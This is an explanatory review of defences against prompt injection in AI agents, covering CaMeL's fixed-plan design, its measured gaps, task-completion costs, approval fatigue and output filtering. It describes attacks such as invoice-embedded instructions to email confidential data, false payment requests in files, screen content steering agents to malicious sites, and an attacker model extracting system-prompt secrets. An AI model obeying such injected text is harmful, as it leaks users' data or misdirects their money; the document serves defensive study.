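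Suppose again that an employee asks an agent to pay an invoice that contains an attacker's instruction to email a confidential price list. Following the account by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

1. A planning model receives the employee's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program that opens the invoice, finds the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
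2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It opens the invoice and stores the text as a variable. The planning model can use the variable's name in its program but never sees the contents.
3. A second model, the quarantined model, reads the invoice and returns the amount and account number. It has no access to the payment or email tools, so the attacker's instruction can't make it send anything.
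4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks this record against a security policy. One policy might forbid sending private data to anyone without permission to read it.

The program contains no step for sending email, and nothing in the invoice can add one. Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity. It doesn't depend on either model recognising the attack, so rewording the injection doesn't help the attacker.

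The attacker can still try to make the quarantined model return a different account number. If that succeeds, the fixed plan will send the money to the wrong person unless a policy in the fourth step stops the payment.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Fixing an agent's plan in advance doesn't stop an injection from corrupting the data the agent handles. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant asked to email today's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in the calendar can't change the recipient or add another action, but it can change the contents of the email.

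The problem is worse when the user tells the agent to follow a document. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation on AgentDojo. In one, the user asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had put a false payment request in that file. CaMeL's developers consider this kind of attack outside the system's scope. A rule based on where data comes from can block all payments based on the file, but it can't separate false requests from real ones. The other injection counted as a success only because the scoring treated a word-for-word quotation of hotel reviews as an attack.

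A plan can also contain choices, such as what to do if a website shows a login page. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. They found that false information on the screen could steer the agent down the wrong branch of its own plan, for instance to a malicious website. They added checks that compared several sources of information, but attacks still got through.

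CaMeL trusts the user's request, so it doesn't protect against malicious text the user pastes into it. A similar problem arises when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent included outside text in its request to another. The second agent treated that text as a trusted instruction and sent private data to the attacker.

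They fixed this by making agents pass instructions and outside data separately. On a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time across five models without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the fix. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL, so these prewritten attacks are a poor measure of how much CaMeL helps the strongest models.

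Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes fails to track a secret's indirect influence on other values. They wrote their own interpreter and used a proof checker to verify that it tracks such influences. Their proof covers programs that language models write while the agent is running, but a program can weaken the protection by explicitly making exceptions to it.

### How many tasks the rules prevent

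The main objection to these defences is that their rules stop agents from adapting to what they read, which is why agents are useful. Measurements of completed tasks largely support this objection for the strictest rules.

*SecureClaw* (2026) compares three defences on the full AgentDojo benchmark. An adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw and Progent, which controls an agent's permissions, each completed 59. SecureClaw lets the agent choose its next step after seeing each result. Its attack success rate was low but not zero. SecureClaw's developers ran the comparison and had to adapt CaMeL for it.

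Other tests show which part of the design blocks the most tasks. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with and without its data policies on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. *SPA* (2026) reports the same comparison on all of AgentDojo for a related system that also plans first.

| System | Data policies | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
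| CaMeL with GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL with MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| SPA | Off | 53.0% | 4 of 949 |
| SPA | On | 29.0% | 0 of 949 |

The fixed plan alone stopped about 99% of the attacks. The data policies stopped the rest, but they also cut completed tasks by nearly half, because legitimate tasks often need the same data flows as fraud. For example, an agent paying an invoice has to use the account number printed on it, so a rule against using account numbers from outside documents blocks genuine payments as well as fraudulent ones. In SPA, such rules stopped about 53% of attempts before the agent could act.

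These results probably understate the value of the data policies. In about two-thirds of Garby and colleagues' combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the plan would never contain. An attacker who knew about the fixed plan would try to corrupt the data instead.

Fixing the plan in advance also reduces the share of tasks an agent completes. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL, with data policies off, lowered completion rates on a set of industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Most failures occurred because the need for another step became clear only after a tool had returned its result, when the plan could no longer be changed. Better planners can anticipate more of these cases, so the loss may continue to shrink as models improve.

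Planning ahead is harder for agents that operate a screen. Foerster and colleagues found that plans for these agents needed about 41 tool calls on average, compared with 5 on AgentDojo. They tested the design on 109 tasks that an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without it. With a fixed plan, the agent completed 28% of the tasks on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. The 57% figure is optimistic for everyday use, because someone would have to recognise which attempt had worked.

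Narrow exceptions can recover some of the lost tasks. Garby and colleagues' own agent decides which outside values a task needs before it reads any outside material, and the program marks those values as acceptable. With GPT-5.2, this agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with its data rules on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both times through a false payment request in a file the user had told the agent to follow. Without the exceptions, the agent blocked that attack but completed fewer tasks.

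The objection is therefore strongest for general assistants, whose developers can't predict what users will ask. A company that builds an agent only to pay invoices can limit payments to accounts it has verified, and lose little by doing so.

### Asking the user

An agent could also ask its user before doing anything risky, instead of blocking the task outright. The user can then allow a genuine payment and refuse a false one, but people who see many requests stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

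Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that people are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research company run a study with 1,053 paid professional testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers knew they were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful than usual.

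Users reject 39% of the plans that the same agent proposes, so they do read some requests, though they may often reject a plan because they want the work done differently.

Requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents that work with files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what the command would do to the user's files.

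More information helps people judge an agent's requests, but not enough. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each about such requests. Half of the requests were unsafe, often because of something the agent had done several steps earlier. For example, an agent might ask to send a report to an approved auditor after copying forbidden data into it.

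| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the summary, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they had only 12 to consider.

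Letting users write rules in advance doesn't stop them from approving unwanted actions if most of the rules tell the agent to ask. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that 114 of 140 user-written rules told the agent to ask. Of the 148 actions agents carried out that went beyond what users wanted, users had approved 133 at the time. A rule against sharing private data would have blocked all unwanted sharing without stopping any that was necessary, so firm rules can work well when a whole category of action is unnecessary.

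Anthropic has replaced most approval requests in its coding agent with a classifier, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product can run without interruptions, but the gap is large. An attacker may still be able to mislead the classifier, since it is also a model. After improvements, it missed 7% of attacks designed to defeat it, and Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

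A sandbox restricts the files and network connections a program can reach, without relying on anyone's judgement at the time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because developers have to configure it for each new capability.

### Checking the output

Application code can also check a model's reply before anyone receives it. It can require a fixed format, remove links that might carry private data to an attacker, or block replies that contain a known password. These checks don't need to recognise the attacker's wording, as attack detectors do.

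In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested this in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, which compared nine configurations, including one with no defence. They put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt and had an attacker model try to extract them, revising its attacks after each round of ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the chatbot and the attacker, with its built-in safety filters off.

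Input screening failed after 39 rounds. Defences that relied on instructions or markers in the prompt lasted between 49 and 277 rounds before the chatbot revealed its secrets. The output filter, alone or combined with all the other defences, had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks. (The paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000.)

The score was perfect because the filter blocked replies that contained text from the system prompt, and the scoring counted only such text as a leak. A reply that paraphrased or encoded a secret could have passed the filter and still counted as safe, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. Most of them work at Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems.

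Their results also don't fully support their conclusion that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. When they combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks obtained something from the system prompt. The highest leak score was 0.10, but one exact secret would have scored 0.30, so the scoring found none of the three secrets in any reply.

The task was also much narrower than most agents' work. Developers can list the passwords in a system prompt, but not every sentence in a company's files that should stay private. A filter on replies to the user also wouldn't stop an agent from emailing a file or paying a false invoice, so those actions need their own checks. Deep and colleagues recommend keeping passwords out of the prompt and letting application code use them when the model requests an action, which is more reliable than filtering.
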